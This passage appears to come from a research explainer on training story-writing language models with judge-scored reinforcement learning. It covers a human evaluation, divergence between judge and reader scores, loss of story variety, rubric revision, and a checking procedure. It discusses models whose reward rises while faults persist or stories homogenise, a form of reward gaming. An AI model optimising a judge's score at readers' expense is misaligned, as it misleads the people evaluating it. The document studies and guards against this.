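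The human study gives more direct evidence. Two annotators with experience in copyediting or freelance writing marked the texts without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers then compared each annotator's overall marks for texts that answered the same prompt. The trained model's 67.5% win rate against its original version (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%) came from 23 wins, 9 losses and 8 ties. The trained model won 14 comparisons, lost 13 and tied 13 against Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times its size.

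Of the two stronger models, the trained one tended to get higher average marks from the annotators for voice, depth and fulfilling the prompt, and the larger Qwen model for coherence and prose craft. The annotators often praised the trained model's ambition but complained of heavy, jargon-filled language and details that contradicted each other. Training therefore seems to have improved its writing overall without fixing the fault that the researchers had tried to penalise.

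Some texts scored much higher with the judge than with a reader. One prompt asked for an extremely scary ghost story with clear internal logic. The benchmark's judge gave the trained model's story 83 out of 100, with full marks for coherence and clarity. One annotator gave it 4 out of 5, calling the explanation muddled but the idea very interesting. The other gave it 1 and wrote, "Not scary. Not a ghost story." There were also disagreements in the other direction. A story that turned washing the dishes into an Arthurian quest got 57 from the judge, while one annotator gave it 5 and the other gave it 2. The researchers chose these texts as illustrations, so they don't show how often such disagreements occur.

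The human study used only 20 prompts, and the annotators' overall marks for the same text differed by an average of 1.13 points on a five-point scale. Twelve of the prompts came from LongBench-Write, which isn't limited to fiction. One asked for a wedding speech and another for the background section of a research paper, so the evidence about stories comes from fewer than 20 prompts.

The model also came from a single training run. The annotators read only its final version, so the study can't show whether readers would have preferred an earlier one. The training judge's scores were still rising when the run ended, so longer training might have improved the stories further or made the side effects worse.

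### Whether the stories become more alike

A reward that scores each story separately doesn't measure variety. GRPO treats five lighthouse stories that each score 60 the same as five completely different stories that each score 60. If lighthouse stories usually score slightly higher than others, training makes them more common. If half of a policy's stories are about lighthouses and each training step raises the odds of a lighthouse story by 5%, they will make up 99% of its stories after about 94 steps. Story Quality penalises clichés, but a judge that reads each story separately can't tell when several share a setting.

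Current models already write very similar stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using simple prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51% and a character called Elias in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

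One of the models, OLMo, comes from a family with public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look there for the source of the pattern. Fewer than 4% of the stories in the later stages of OLMo 3's training contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the examples the model learned to imitate, 8.0% in the data used to teach it preferences and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Training seems to have greatly amplified a rare pattern, but Hamilton and Mimno can't separate the effect of rewards from that of the data.

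Other evidence comes from outside fiction. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a model's answers stayed varied while the model learned from examples but became less varied after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper also gives a mathematical argument that training on a single score, including with GRPO, tends to reduce variety.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a model that solved database problems in five styles. After GRPO, it wrote most of its answers in one style, despite the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty is calculated on the model's current answers, so dropping a style barely increases it. A version calculated on the original model's answers preserved the styles much better. Rajendhran and colleagues, who used no drift penalty, did not measure how much their model's stories differed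 from one another.

There is one possible counterexample in fiction. Li and colleagues trained their judge on screenwriters' choices and found that their larger policies became less predictable from word to word during training. But this measures variety in wording, and a policy can phrase the same plot in many ways.

None of these studies compares the variety of a model's stories before and after training on a judge's scores alone. The theory and the results from other tasks make a loss of variety likely, but its size in fiction is unknown.

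Researchers can also reward variety directly. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on groups of ten stories. Each story earned extra reward if its genre, tone, style and names added variety to the group. A broken story can easily differ from the rest, so stories earned this reward only if they passed at least two of three basic checks, such as being complete and following the prompt.

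Ten stories for one prompt covered an average of about 1.9 of nine genres before training and 3.4 afterwards. Three people then rated sets of five stories from this model and from two models trained with earlier methods for increasing variety.

| Method | Quality, out of 5 | Variety, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos | 4.02 | 3.87 |
| Diversity Quality Optimization | 4.01 | 2.82 |
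| Diversified Direct Preference Optimization | 1.79 | 2.95 |

Greater variety therefore didn't have to lower quality, although the human raters didn't see stories from the original model. Much of the gain depended on first training the model on novels and other long fiction. Without that stage, the average variety score rose only from 0.38 to 0.45, compared with 0.71 for the full method. The experiment used very simple quality checks, so it doesn't show whether a variety reward would work alongside a demanding rubric like Story Quality.

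### Correcting an incomplete rubric

The most direct remedy is to add a penalty for each fault that appears. Someone has to notice the fault first, and the penalty has to outweigh the rewards that encourage it. Too heavy a penalty can cause a new problem. For example, EQ-Bench Longform's original formula gave a collapsed model credit for having no metaphors.

Researchers can also revise the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work arguing that a fixed rubric misses faults that emerge as the policy changes. They also cite methods that develop new criteria by comparing answers. *Writer-R1* (2026) applies a changing rubric to open-ended writing. If the policy writes stories, a model could compare recent stories with earlier ones and propose a criterion for any difference the rubric doesn't cover, such as every story now ending in a reunion. A person would still need to check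 the new criterion, because the difference might be an improvement.

Changing the rubric makes scores harder to compare over time. Rajendhran and colleagues revised their rubric between experiments, so scores from the older version can't be compared directly with those from the final one. Researchers who revise a rubric during training should keep an unchanged copy for measurement.

Having a judge compare stories from earlier and later in training without the rubric takes little effort and can reveal a fault that no criterion mentions. The comparison is less trustworthy for fiction than for medical answers, because judges agree only weakly with readers about stories and some overrate ornate nonsense. If the judge prefers the earlier stories, people should read the pairs before anyone changes the rubric. A preference for the later stories doesn't rule out a fault, since the judge may favor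 stories that have it.

Human reading is the best check on whether stories have improved, but it is expensive compared with training a small model. Rajendhran and colleagues paid two annotators $650 for 120 readings, about $5.40 each, while training the model cost just under $500. At that rate, two people could each read 20 stories from the original model and 20 from each of three later versions for about $870. With 20 prompts, they would detect a large change but could miss a small one. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many prompts.

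### A checking procedure

These results suggest the following checks for a story policy:

1. Before training, choose at least 20 prompts that training won't use, and have the original model write five stories for each.
2. At regular intervals, have the policy write five new stories for each of the same prompts.
3. Have a held-out judge score the stories with the rubric. Look at each dimension and at story length, because the total can rise while one fault gets worse.
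4. Have a judge from another company compare old and new stories without the rubric, showing each pair in both orders.
5. Compare the five stories for each prompt with one another. Count repeated names, settings, genres and endings, and check whether there are more repeats than before training.
6. Give at least two readers one old and one new story for each prompt, chosen at random and unlabelled. Ask which they prefer and what bothered them. Have them also read any pairs on which the judges in steps 3 and 4 disagreed.
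7. If readers keep naming a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, add a criterion for it and resume training from the last version without the fault.
8. Keep the version whose stories readers like best, even if a later version earns a higher reward.
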